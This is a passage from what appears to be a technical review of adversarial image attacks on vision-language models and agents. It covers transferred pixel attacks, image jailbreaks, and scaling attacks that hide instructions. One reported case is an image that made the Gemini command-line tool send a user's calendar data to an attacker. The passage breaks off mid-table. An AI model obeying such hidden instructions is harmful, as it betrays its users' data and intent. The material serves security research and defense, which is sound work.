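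Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA, from October 2026, varies the brightness and color of the altered image during the search, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact rendering. It also no longer forces matches between parts of the two images that have no good counterpart. Removing the brightness and color variation lowered average success on six commercial models from 85.5 to 67.5 percent.

The progress in attacks is clearest when they are compared on a single model. On GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 23.0 percent for M-Attack, 27.6 percent for FOA-Attack, 36.9 percent for M-Attack-V2, 38.3 percent for MPCAttack and 60.8 percent for PRAF-Attack. Jia and colleagues measured 67.2 percent for IAU-FOA on the same model. The two studies used slightly different prompts and gave the older attacks different encoders, but their figures for those attacks on GPT-5.4 differ by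 no more than two percentage points.

IAU-FOA also works on the models of summer 2026. In August, Jia and colleagues tested it on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model. Its average success rate was 66.7 percent, compared with 45.2 percent for MPCAttack and 41.7 percent for M-Attack-V2.

### The same images sent to successive models

Because the search doesn't involve the target model, researchers can test the same altered images on old and new versions. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs of images, two model versions from each of three companies, and eight attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent. It omits Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, which didn't exceed 1 percent on any of these models. AdvDiffVLM uses an image generator to make the altered picture and does not keep to the 16/255 limit.

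| Attack | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 30.4 | 32.2 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| M-Attack | 44.2 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 27.9 | 68.1 | 23.0 |
| FOA-Attack | 50.7 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 32.1 | 71.2 | 27.6 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 64.5 | 70.2 | 63.0 | 43.8 | 83.9 | 36.9 |
| MPCAttack | 67.1 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 62.5 | 87.9 | 38.3 |
| PRAF-Attack | 69.2 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 92.5 | 60.8 |

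All six attacks in the table did worse on the newer GPT and Gemini models and better on the newer Claude. PRAF-Attack's rise on Claude was 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs per model, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about four points, so the rise is probably real. The 1.8-point rise for AdvDiffVLM could easily be noise.

Attack success may have fallen on newer GPT and Gemini models partly because of the age of the attacks. Researchers develop attacks against current models and publish those that work, so a later model has an advantage over older attacks even if it is no more robust in general. The figures for GPT fit this explanation. MPCAttack was less than half as successful on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-4o, whereas PRAF-Attack, whose developers included GPT-5.4 in their tests, was about a third less successful. This explanation can't account for the results on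 Claude, where the older attacks also became more successful on newer models.

An earlier comparison makes a steady trend even less likely. Li and colleagues found that MPCAttack succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o (88.0 percent versus 78.4 percent). M-Attack and FOA-Attack also did better on GPT-5. OpenAI's models thus became easier to mislead between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and then much harder by GPT-5.4.

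Jia and colleagues' results extend the comparison to newer versions. The table again gives success rates in percent.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
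| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |

The older attacks worked slightly better on GPT-5.5 and then less well again on GPT-5.6. On Gemini, their success rate changed little and, if anything, rose. Claude Opus 5 was somewhat harder to mislead than Opus 4.8. The comparison mixes models of different sizes, such as Sonnet and Opus, so not every difference reflects a change of generation.

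IAU-FOA's average of 66.7 percent on the five newest models is 8.3 points below its average on the other six, mostly because three of the newest five are from OpenAI, whose models are the hardest to mislead, compared with two of the other six. If each company counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0 percent on the older models to 71.9 percent on the newest, and the whole decline comes from GPT and Claude.

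OpenAI's newer models resist old attacks better, but the best current attack matters more to users, and it succeeds almost as often as M-Attack did on GPT-4o. M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 57.6 percent of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 68.1 percent in Wang and colleagues'. More than a year later, IAU-FOA succeeded on the GPT-5.6 models between 55.7 and 61.4 percent of the time.

### How much depends on the scoring

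These changes mostly keep the same direction under stricter scoring, although the success rates fall sharply. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with higher similarity thresholds. At 0.7, which requires the two descriptions to share the same core meaning, PRAF-Attack's success rate was 73.7 percent on GPT-4o and 31.8 percent on GPT-5.4. On Claude, it rose from 41.9 percent for version 4.6 to 49.6 percent for 4.7. At 0.9, which requires nearly identical meaning, the two Claude versions were too close to tell apart, at 9.0 and 9.5 percent. Claude 4.7 was therefore more likely to report the attacker's subject, but hardly more likely to describe the target image in full.

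Changing the images and the reference descriptions can matter more than changing the model. Li and colleagues also tested MPCAttack on photographs from Flickr30K, a collection with five human-written captions per image. They compared the models' descriptions with those captions instead of the models' own descriptions of the target. The attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 88.0 to 24.8 percent. They suggest that one short description can't cover everything that five people mentioned.

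The sample affects the results even when the scoring method is the same. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5 percent on six commercial models in tests with 100 pairs, but 75.0 percent on the same models with the full 1,000.

### Did Claude's higher cap cause the rise?

All the stronger attacks did better on the first Claude version with the higher cap. Some readers might take this as a natural experiment showing that resolution makes models vulnerable.

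The images were too small for the cap to have a direct effect. Jia and colleagues resized their source images to 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues don't give the size of the images they sent, but their method ends at the full height of the image, and its last stage is 224 pixels. A 224-pixel square takes only 64 visual tokens on either Claude tier. The researchers would have had to enlarge their images almost fivefold, to more than 1,092 pixels a side, before the cap made any difference.

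The cap could have mattered indirectly. Anthropic may have replaced or retrained the encoder to support larger images, and this may also have changed how the encoder processes small ones. In that case, the attacks succeeded more often because of the encoder, and lowering the cap on the new model would not reverse the increase.

A much larger rise came before Anthropic raised the cap. MPCAttack succeeded 8.2 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 in Li and colleagues' tests, and 67.1 percent of the time on Claude 4.6 in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different methods, but their results for this attack on GPT-4o were less than ten percentage points apart, so the difference in method probably explains only a small part of the gap. After Anthropic raised the cap, the rate was similar, at 72.4 percent for Opus 4.8 and 68.3 percent for Opus 5.

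Claude 3.5 may have been bad at describing these images rather than robust to the attacks. MPCAttack made its description depart from the source image 66.7 percent of the time, but rarely made it describe the attacker's subject. Chain of Attack and AnyAttack also appeared to change Claude 3.5's descriptions 36.1 and 42.2 percent of the time, respectively, compared with at most 13.4 percent for the GPT and Gemini models in the same test. A model that often misdescribes slightly degraded images will look safe in a test that counts only descriptions of the attacker's subject.

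Better perception could even make these attacks more effective. Li and colleagues observed that the pixel changes computed by MPCAttack resemble the target image more than those of earlier attacks. If the attacker has in effect drawn a faint bus over the dog, a model better at picking out faint shapes may be more likely to report the bus. This would fit the rise in attack success from Claude 3.5 to 4.6, but not the fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and nobody has tested it.

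Results for OpenAI's models also count against a simple link between higher image size caps and greater vulnerability. GPT-5.5 accepts much larger images than GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues found that MPCAttack succeeded 87.9 percent of the time on GPT-4o, while Jia and colleagues found that it succeeded only 45.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.5. The test images were small, so these results don't show that higher caps protect a model either.

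Several other things may have changed between Claude 4.6 and 4.7:

- the encoder's design, patch size and training images
- the connector and the language model, including its size
- how the service enlarges, compresses or otherwise prepares small images
- filters that check images or answers
- how the model describes a picture that looks odd or contains traces of two subjects

Anthropic has published too little about these to settle which matters. Wang and colleagues write that several factors may influence differences between versions. They also list the earlier model only as "Claude 4.6," a version that exists as both Sonnet and Opus. If they compared a Sonnet with an Opus, some of the rise could be due to the difference in model size.

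Adding or removing a step that smooths images before the model processes them could change attack success by more than the 7.3 points between Claude 4.6 and 4.7, and a company could make such a change between versions without announcing it. Jia and colleagues applied simple defenses to their altered images before sending them to six commercial models. JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5 to 80.3 percent. A median filter, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of the three-by-three block centered on it, lowered it to 60.5 percent.

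### Making a model misread and making it misbehave

These attacks change what a model sees. Other attacks, called jailbreaks, use an image to make a model comply with harmful requests, and computed pixel changes have transferred much less well for that purpose. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to search for universal jailbreaks, single images that would work with many different harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were computed for but had little or no effect on others, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-identical models, such as two training stages of the same model.

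The difference probably arises because one attack targets the image encoder and the other targets the language model. If several encoders represent an image as a bus, another encoder often will too, because encoders learn to recognize many of the same things. To stop a language model from refusing, the image has to produce visual tokens that have a particular effect inside that model, and each model learns to use those tokens in its own way. A higher resolution cap would give an attacker more pixels to alter, but it wouldn't remove this obstacle.

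Wang and colleagues' transferred attack failed in one example where the target image contained dense text and the source image had strong black-and-white textures. They explain that their method relies on broad shapes, which a page of text lacks. The method is therefore better suited to planting an object than a written instruction.

Jailbreaks transfer more easily when they rely on meaning. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) presents 47,524 attacks, each a pair of an image and a prompt, built using six open models. The attacks cover 7,826 harmful aims, from fraud to cybercrime. The researchers sent samples of about 1,100 attacks per method to commercial models, and an automated classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. Among the methods, BAP alters the image and the typed prompt together, and IDEATOR works through a conversation. MML, FC-Attack and CS-DJ put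 the harmful request into the image as text, which FC-Attack arranges as a flowchart. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 7.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 15.9 | 49.1 |
| IDEATOR | 8.8 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 30.5 | 37.8 |
| MML | 56.2 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 76.0 | 84.6 |
| FC-Attack | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 71.4 |
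| CS-DJ | 77.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the attack success rate rose sharply for BAP and IDEATOR, collapsed for MML and fell slightly for the other two methods. The average across the five methods barely changed, from 44.3 to 43.5 percent. The new version would therefore have looked far less safe in a test using only BAP and far safer in one using only MML.

This pattern is hard to attribute to resolution. If the higher cap had made Claude 4.7 more vulnerable by making text in images easier to read, the three methods that rely on such text should have improved the most, but all three did worse. Changes in training or filtering are a more likely explanation, since they can block one style of request but not another. Gallivanone and colleagues report that the Claude Opus models returned empty answers much more often than the GPT models, probably because of content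 filters, and they counted the empty answers as failed attacks.

The fall for MML may be somewhat exaggerated. Gallivanone and colleagues say they used the same fixed sample for every model, with 20 attacks from each subcategory, but the MML percentages for Opus 4.6 don't correspond to whole numbers of attacks in groups of that size. That model apparently received a different sample, though this alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 53 points. The classifier can also misjudge answers that mix harmful and harmless material, and GPT models may score higher partly because they nearly always give a full answer.

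### A test that would isolate resolution

Outsiders can test one commercial model at several image sizes because they choose the size of the images they send. Anthropic's older token limit allows square images of up to 1,092 pixels a side, and its newer one allows up to 1,932. Researchers could therefore imitate the older limit on a newer Claude model by shrinking images before sending them.

Researchers would first need an attack computed at 1,932 pixels. The usual CLIP encoders are poorly suited to computing it, because their input size is so small that the search gains nothing from finer detail. Open models with tiling or variable grids would let the search use the full image. The amount each pixel is allowed to change would have to stay the same at every image size.

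The researchers could then send the same Claude model four versions of each picture:

1. the attacked image at 1,932 pixels
2. the same attacked image, shrunk to 1,092 pixels
3. a new attack computed directly at 1,092 pixels
4. the attack from version 3, enlarged to 1,932 pixels

Comparing the first two would show how much of an existing attack the older cap would have removed. Comparing the first and third would show whether an attacker who adapts to each size still does better with the larger one. The fourth version would use more tokens than the third without giving the attacker finer control, which would help separate the effect of token count from the effect of detail. The encoder, language model and filters would be the same throughout, provided Anthropic did not change the service during the test.

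Testing unaltered images at each size would show how often the model misdescribes a picture without any attack. Adding random noise of the same strength as the attack would show how much of the damage comes from poor image quality. Researchers would also need an attack with an intermediate success rate, and would have to report the exact model, the date and the file format. These tests would not cover attacks designed for the way a service resizes images, because those depend on the resizing method as well as the final size.

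## Does resizing open a gap between what people and models see?

When software shrinks an image before a model processes it, the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees. Usually the model's version is only less sharp. But an attacker who knows how the software shrinks images can make one whose content changes when it is shrunk, so that a person sees a harmless photograph while the model receives an instruction. A higher resolution cap might reduce this threat because the software would shrink images less.

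### Why shrinking can change a picture

The crudest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Suppose an attacker takes a row of 16 light gray pixels, each with a brightness of 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, and turns the first and ninth black. The software then shrinks the row to four pixels, either by keeping the first of every four or by averaging each group of four.

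| | Pixels 1–4 | Pixels 5–8 | Pixels 9–12 | Pixels 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 200 |
| Keep every fourth pixel | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Average each group | 150 | 200 | 150 | 200 |

The first method makes half of the small row black, although the attacker changed only two pixels in 16. Averaging reduces the contrast from 200 steps to 50. In a two-dimensional image, the first method keeps only one pixel in 16, and averaging reduces the contrast to 12.5 steps. The attacker would have to blacken a whole block to turn its averaged pixel black, and a person would also see that change.

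Most shrinking methods, or filters, lie between these two. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two quantities. One is the scaling ratio β, the original width divided by the new width. The other is the filter's width σ, the number of neighboring original pixels in a row that it combines into each new one. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most

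$$r \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}$$

In the example, β is 4 and σ is 1 for the first method, so the share r is 1/16. The smaller r is, the fewer pixels an attacker has to alter and the harder the changes are to notice. The attacker can often reduce r by sending a larger image.

Quiring and colleagues found that two common software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, kept the filter width σ at 1, 2 or 4 for their most popular filters, regardless of the original image's size. A third library, Pillow, widened all but its simplest filter in proportion to the scaling ratio, so that every pixel affected the result. All three also offered area scaling, which averages the pixels in each block with equal weight.

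### From a sheep to a stolen calendar

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack against image classifiers. Each of the nine popular networks the researchers examined accepted only one input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so nearly every application had to resize its images. They altered a picture of a sheep to turn into a wolf when shrunk, and Baidu's image service labeled it "Grey Wolf" with 94 percent confidence. Attacks also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, although the researchers had to find by trial which filter and size each one used.

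The classifier correctly recognized the wolf it received. Unlike an adversarial image, such a picture doesn't exploit a flaw in the model, so making the model more robust to small pixel changes would not help.

Quiring and colleagues tested whether people would notice the hidden pictures by showing 36 participants attack images and asking what they contained. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's two wider filters, participants always spotted the hidden pictures. The researchers then designed attacks against area scaling. These attacks always produced the intended small picture, but they overwrote so much of the original that the change was obvious.

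The other defense works with any filter. It finds the pixels the filter will use and replaces each with the median of nearby pixels. This stopped every standard attack and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6 percent of cases, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. Attackers who knew about the defense had to alter so many pixels that participants noticed in the vast majority of cases.

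These results concern hiding one photograph inside another. A short instruction needs only a few legible letters, so an attacker may be able to hide it with weaker contrast.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used the same principle to hide instructions. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes successful attacks on the Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. The researchers first sent test patterns to each system to identify its resizing filter. The deception was especially effective in Vertex AI Studio because users saw the original image instead of the smaller version the model received.

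In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to the command-line tool, and the hidden text made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also depended on the tool's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, because the default settings for that connection approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits didn't report how often the attack worked, and the demonstration doesn't show whether criminals have used such attacks.

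Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model will receive. It does not recommend relying on the filter that seems least vulnerable, because attackers are not limited to common filters. It most strongly recommends requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### How much a higher cap helps

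A higher cap lowers the scaling ratio and can remove the shrinking altogether. Anthropic accepts images of up to 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, which limits how far an attacker can raise the ratio. The table gives the ratio for three image sizes under the older and newer Claude limits.

| Image sent | Older limit | Newer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 1.3 | Not shrunk |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
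| 8,000 × 8,000 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The newer limit closes the gap for an ordinary screenshot. For the largest image, it reduces the ratio from well above 5, where participants in Quiring and colleagues' study missed most attacks, to somewhat below 5. With a filter of fixed width 2, the share of pixels that affect the resized image would rise from about 7 to 23 percent, so an attacker would have to alter three times as much of the picture. With area scaling, every pixel would affect the resized image under either limit.

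The size of the image an attacker uploads matters as much as the model's resolution cap. Reducing the largest permitted upload from 8,000 to 4,000 pixels a side would halve the maximum downscaling ratio without any change to the model. Raising the resolution cap would also lower the ratio, but small text in the original would stay legible to the model.

### The same 300 images at four sizes

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how the attack's success depends on the image's final size. They generated 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels, combining 30 instructions with 10 textured scenes such as dense foliage or woven fabric. The image generator worked the letters into the texture so that a model would read them only once the image was much smaller.

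The researchers sent each image to four commercial models at full size and again after shrinking it, and asked for a description that included any visible text. Another model compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as successful if the target model's description left out the instruction at full size but included it at the smaller size. The table gives the success rates in percent at the two smallest sizes.

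| Model | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3 | 7.0 |
| Average | 58.75 | 17.68 |

The average fell further to 6.85 percent at 224 pixels and 5.60 percent at 336. No model exceeded 10.7 percent at either size. Because the images and the full-size answers stayed the same, the decline means the models recovered fewer instructions from the larger versions.

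A 64-pixel image is far smaller than anything a current service produces by shrinking a screenshot. It takes nine visual tokens on Claude, and Anthropic warns of mistakes on images under 200 pixels. The researchers shrank the images themselves and describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test. The attack rarely worked at sizes closer to those models use in practice.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do at those sizes. During training, Zhao and colleagues kept the images that an open Qwen model could read at 64 pixels but not at 512. This tuned the generator to the smallest size, so its images might do worse at others. The researchers did not train a version for 224 or 336 pixels. They also started from 512-pixel images throughout, so the ratio of original to final size fell from 8 to 1.5 as the final size grew, and the results can't separate the effects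 of the ratio and the final size.

The study compared a model's answers at two image sizes. It did not compare the model with people, and the researchers do not claim that people would overlook the text. The effect resembles that of large words in ASCII art, which models also read better in small images. A person who stepped back from the screen might see the letters too.

Agents that read a hidden instruction rarely acted on it. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages that also contained ordinary buttons and controls planted by the attacker, and let agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash navigate them. Compared with the baseline condition, the share of trials in which the agent reported the hidden instruction rose from 12.7 to 30.3 percent with GPT-4o and from 37.3 to 67.7 percent with Gemini. Compromised behavior rose only from 1.67 to 3.67 percent with GPT-4o and from 2.33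 to 4.00 percent with Gemini. If each rate comes from the full 300 cases, the increases are from 5 to 11 trials and from 7 to 12, small enough to be due to chance.

### Comparing the image with smaller copies

Software can look for instructions that appear only at some image sizes. Zhao and colleagues' ScaleGuard has a model read the full-size image and nine smaller copies, made with three filters at each of three sizes. It rejects the image if the model consistently reads text in the smaller copies that it did not read in the full-size image.

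A separate experiment tested ScaleGuard with an open Qwen model and images shrunk to 64 pixels. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent. It rejected 28 of these and none of 70 matched harmless images.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to evade it. The researchers selected eight successful images that ScaleGuard had missed, used them to retrain the generator, and tested 40 new images. The attack succeeded on 17 of these (42.5 percent) without the check and 6 (15.0 percent) with it. ScaleGuard again rejected none of the 40 harmless images.

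ScaleGuard rejected 27.5 percent of the attacks after they were retrained, down from 40.0 percent. But the retrained attacks also succeeded less often without ScaleGuard, so the changes that helped them evade detection may also have weakened them. One round of retraining on eight images is a mild test, and a persistent attacker could retrain many times. ScaleGuard also requires ten readings of every image, and the study does not report how long that takes.

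Simpler defenses (averaging, median filtering, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking) left the attack's success rate between 67 and 69 percent, compared with 68 percent without a defense. This is consistent with the findings of Quiring and colleagues. A better filter stops their attacks because those depend on a few pixels that a poor filter picks out. It doesn't stop this attack, because these images carry the letters in broad patterns of light and dark, which survive averaging.

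### Chameleon's higher success rate

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a much higher average success rate of 84.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 percent for attacks that do not adapt. The attack program changes an image slightly, sends it to the model, scores the answer, and uses the score to choose the next change. The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects the result.

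| | Zhao and colleagues | Zeeshan and Satti |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | Four commercial models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Images | 300 | 20, in 100 trials per search method |
| Original size | 512 × 512 | For example, 4,368 × 4,368 |
| Feedback from the target | None | After each attempt |
| Success | Hidden instruction read only after shrinking | Attacker's goal reached, including a changed classification |

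Feedback alone would give Chameleon a large advantage, because it can keep altering an image until the target model's answer changes. Its criterion for success is also easier to meet. Its reported success rates are identical to the rates at which the model gave unintended classifications or responses, so a success does not necessarily mean that the model read a hidden command.

Chameleon may not depend on shrinking. Its success rate varied only from 86 to 92 percent across three resizing filters, although the filter should matter a great deal if the attack exploits which pixels survive. Zeeshan and Satti attribute the small variation to a general weakness in how models process shrunken images. But ordinary adversarial changes that affect the model at any size would produce the same pattern, and the study did not test whether the altered images also worked without resizing.

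The average size of the changes corresponds to about 18 to 22 brightness steps per color value, roughly twice that of the changes used in the transferred attacks on commercial models. The paper calls the changes imperceptible but reports no test with human viewers.

The figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 84.5 percent, while the results section gives 87 percent for one search method and 91 percent for the other. The average number of search steps is about twice the number of model calls, although each step requires a response from the model. The study is reasonable evidence that feedback helps an attacker, but its success rate is a poor measure of how often resizing reveals a hidden instruction.

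### What an attacker can learn about the patch grid

Even when an image isn't shrunk, a model divides it in ways that a person does not see. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steal the Patch Size* that outsiders can work out this division from a model's mistakes. They gave models a six-by-six grid of colored squares and asked how large it was, which a person can answer at a glance.

If each square is a whole number of patches wide, the borders between squares fall between patches, so every patch contains a single color. The encoder then gets little direct evidence of the borders, and the model counts badly. As the researchers varied the size of the squares, accuracy dropped at regular intervals, which revealed a patch size of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 4.5 and 16 pixels for GPT-4.1-mini. The result for Claude fits Anthropic's published token size of 28 by 28 pixels if each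 token merges a two-by-two block of patches.

GPT-4o at first showed no such pattern, which suggested that the service was resizing every image to one size. The researchers added blank borders of different widths and inferred a size of 512 pixels and a patch size of 16. A full test took 48,000 questions. A smaller one, with about 200 images per square size, would cost $10 to $50.

Knowing how the target resizes images modestly improved transferred attacks. Hu and colleagues computed image changes of at most 8/255 on open models and adjusted them to the target's resizing method. The success rate rose from 78.5 to 86.5 percent on GPT-4o and from 13.5 to 18.5 percent on Claude 3.7. The adjusted attacks could also be specific to one model, and those aimed at GPT-4o succeeded on Claude only 4.5 percent of the time.

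The researchers recommend randomly varying the resizing, dividing the image with overlapping convolutional layers or similar designs, and limiting suspicious series of questions. Keeping the resizing method secret would be a weak defense. Anthropic publishes code that computes the exact size to which Claude's software resizes an image, because developers need that size to locate objects.

### Different images that become identical

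Resizing can also remove details that people can see. If software shrinks an image by averaging pairs of pixels, a pair with brightness 110 and 90 gives the same result as a pair with 100 and 100. A pattern built from such pairs is visible in the original but disappears from the smaller image.

*Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make pairs of images that have different correct answers but become numerically identical after resizing. In one pair, the first image contained three marks and the second two, so no model could count the marks correctly in both, however well it reasoned.

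They made 45 such pairs for three open models. All 45 matched exactly after processing, while none of 147 control attempts did. For one model that uses tiling, the pattern had to vanish both from nine tiles, each shrunk by a factor of two, and from a copy of the whole image shrunk by a factor of six. It did in all 20 pairs built for that model. Giving a model both tiles and an overview therefore does not guarantee that it receives all the detail a person can see.

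The method worked in 17 of 20 resizing setups, all 17 of which shrank the image by a whole-number factor. The other three used fractional ratios, and the researchers proved that their construction could not work there. The method also fails when a model receives images at their original size. When the researchers resized 200 ordinary benchmark images to suit the method, only 48 could carry an exact pattern, and the marks were clearly legible in eight.

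Cakiroglu and colleagues built the pairs to test how systems handle missing evidence, but the same effect could help someone show people a message that an automated moderation system can't detect. Area scaling resisted the earlier attacks by making it hard to plant a new picture in the smaller image. It doesn't protect against this effect, because any method that turns many pixels into a few has to discard some differences.

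### Answers that change at tile boundaries

In models with tiling or variable grids, changing an image's height or width by one pixel can change how the software divides it. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a one-pixel difference in height reduced the number of tiles from four to two. The model, MiniCPM-V 4.5, then answered "1" instead of "24" to a question about a number in a photograph.

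Researchers compared two kinds of one-pixel resize on seven open models and four sets of questions. One kind changed the tile layout or token grid, and the other left it unchanged. Answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the layout or grid changed. The average difference ranged from 3.8 points for one Qwen3-VL model to 10.5 for InternVL3, although the InternVL samples were small.

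Further tests on four of the models changed the layout and the pixels separately. Changing only the layout altered more answers than changing only the pixels, by 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Using the same layout for both versions made answers more consistent, whether that layout had more tokens or fewer. The instability therefore comes from switching layouts rather than from a high token count.

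Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors caused by a switch and asked the models to read the relevant part of the image, without changing the visual tokens. The models transcribed the answer correctly in 59.3 percent of cases, so the switch had affected how they used the text more than whether they could read it.

An attacker could exploit this by choosing an image's dimensions, without altering anything a person would notice. But the effect is small and can correct a model's errors as easily as cause them, so the attacker would have to test different sizes on the target model. Lin and colleagues did not test attacks, and it is unknown whether a switch affects how often models follow hidden instructions.

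Over a wider range of sizes, tiled models may be steadier than variable-grid models. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same images at 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. Accuracy varied most for Qwen2.5-VL, which uses a variable grid. However, about four-fifths of that variation came from the improvement from 36.2 percent at the smallest size to 59.9 percent at the largest. The measure counts such gains as instability, so it reveals little about sudden changes at a boundary.

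### Refusing images that are too large

The most direct way to stop a service from changing an image is to reject it when it exceeds the cap. Anthropic began doing this for agents' screenshots with the tools it introduced in August 2026. Its earlier guide, *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, warned that oversized screenshots were "silently downscaled."

The stated reason is accuracy, not security. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to the new tools, explains that Claude gives a click's position in the coordinates of the image it received. If the service shrank the image without the developer's knowledge, the click would land in the wrong place.

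Refusing oversized images only moves the shrinking to the developer's own software, where a poor filter could reveal a hidden instruction just as well. But the developer can then choose the filter, keep a copy of the exact image that Claude receives and show it to the user.

Other images sent to Claude are shrunk by default, although developers can choose to get an error instead. OpenAI rejects only the largest images and shrinks others to fit the smaller maximum sizes of particular models and detail settings.

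A developer can avoid the problem by running the agent on a virtual screen small enough to need no resizing. Anthropic recommends 1,024 by 768 or 1,280 by 720 pixels for general desktop tasks, and both fit within even the older limit. Claude can request a close-up of part of the screen for more detail, but the software may have to resize that close-up, so the choice of filter still matters there.

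## Do agents with sharper vision obey hidden instructions more often?

Claude Opus 4.7 accepts more than three times as many pixels as Opus 4.6, but malicious instructions on the screen succeed against it far less often in Anthropic's tests. Sharper vision therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more likely to obey such instructions. However, the tests are weak evidence on whether sharper vision adds risk, because Opus 4.6 could already find the instructions and Anthropic changed more than the resolution cap between the two models.

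### Reading, accepting and acting

An agent works in a loop. Software captures the screen, the model picks an action, software turns it into a click or keystroke, and the next screenshot shows the result. Computer-use agents that receive only screenshots need enough detail to find small controls, but many browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's elements, taken from its code, so they can pick a button by number.

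Nearly every screenshot contains material from strangers, such as advertisements, product photos and emails. An attacker can often get text onto the screen by listing a product or sending a message, without breaking into anything. The user may not be watching. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested instructions that a person would usually notice, assuming that someone who delegates a task to an agent doesn't supervise it. If nobody is watching, the attacker can write in letters large enough for any model to read, and a higher resolution cap makes no difference. The cap matters more when the attacker has to hide the text from the user.

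To do harm, an agent has to complete the action as well as read the instruction and accept it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{reads}) \times P(\text{completes} \mid \text{accepts})$$

Higher resolution could help an attacker at the last step as well as the first, because the agent has to click in the right place. Many studies combine these steps into one success rate, although the rates for each step can differ widely. For example, when shrinking an image revealed hidden text, agents reported the text in up to two-thirds of trials but acted on it in about 4 percent.

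Cao and colleagues measured attempts and completed attacks separately. They built 306 test pages that imitated Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each page contained a harmful instruction, such as to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form. Three language models read the log of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the harmful task and whether it had completed it. The table gives both rates in percent for two Claude models that controlled a whole computer.

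| Site | Sonnet 3.5, attempted | Sonnet 3.5, completed | Sonnet 3.7, attempted | Sonnet 3.7, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
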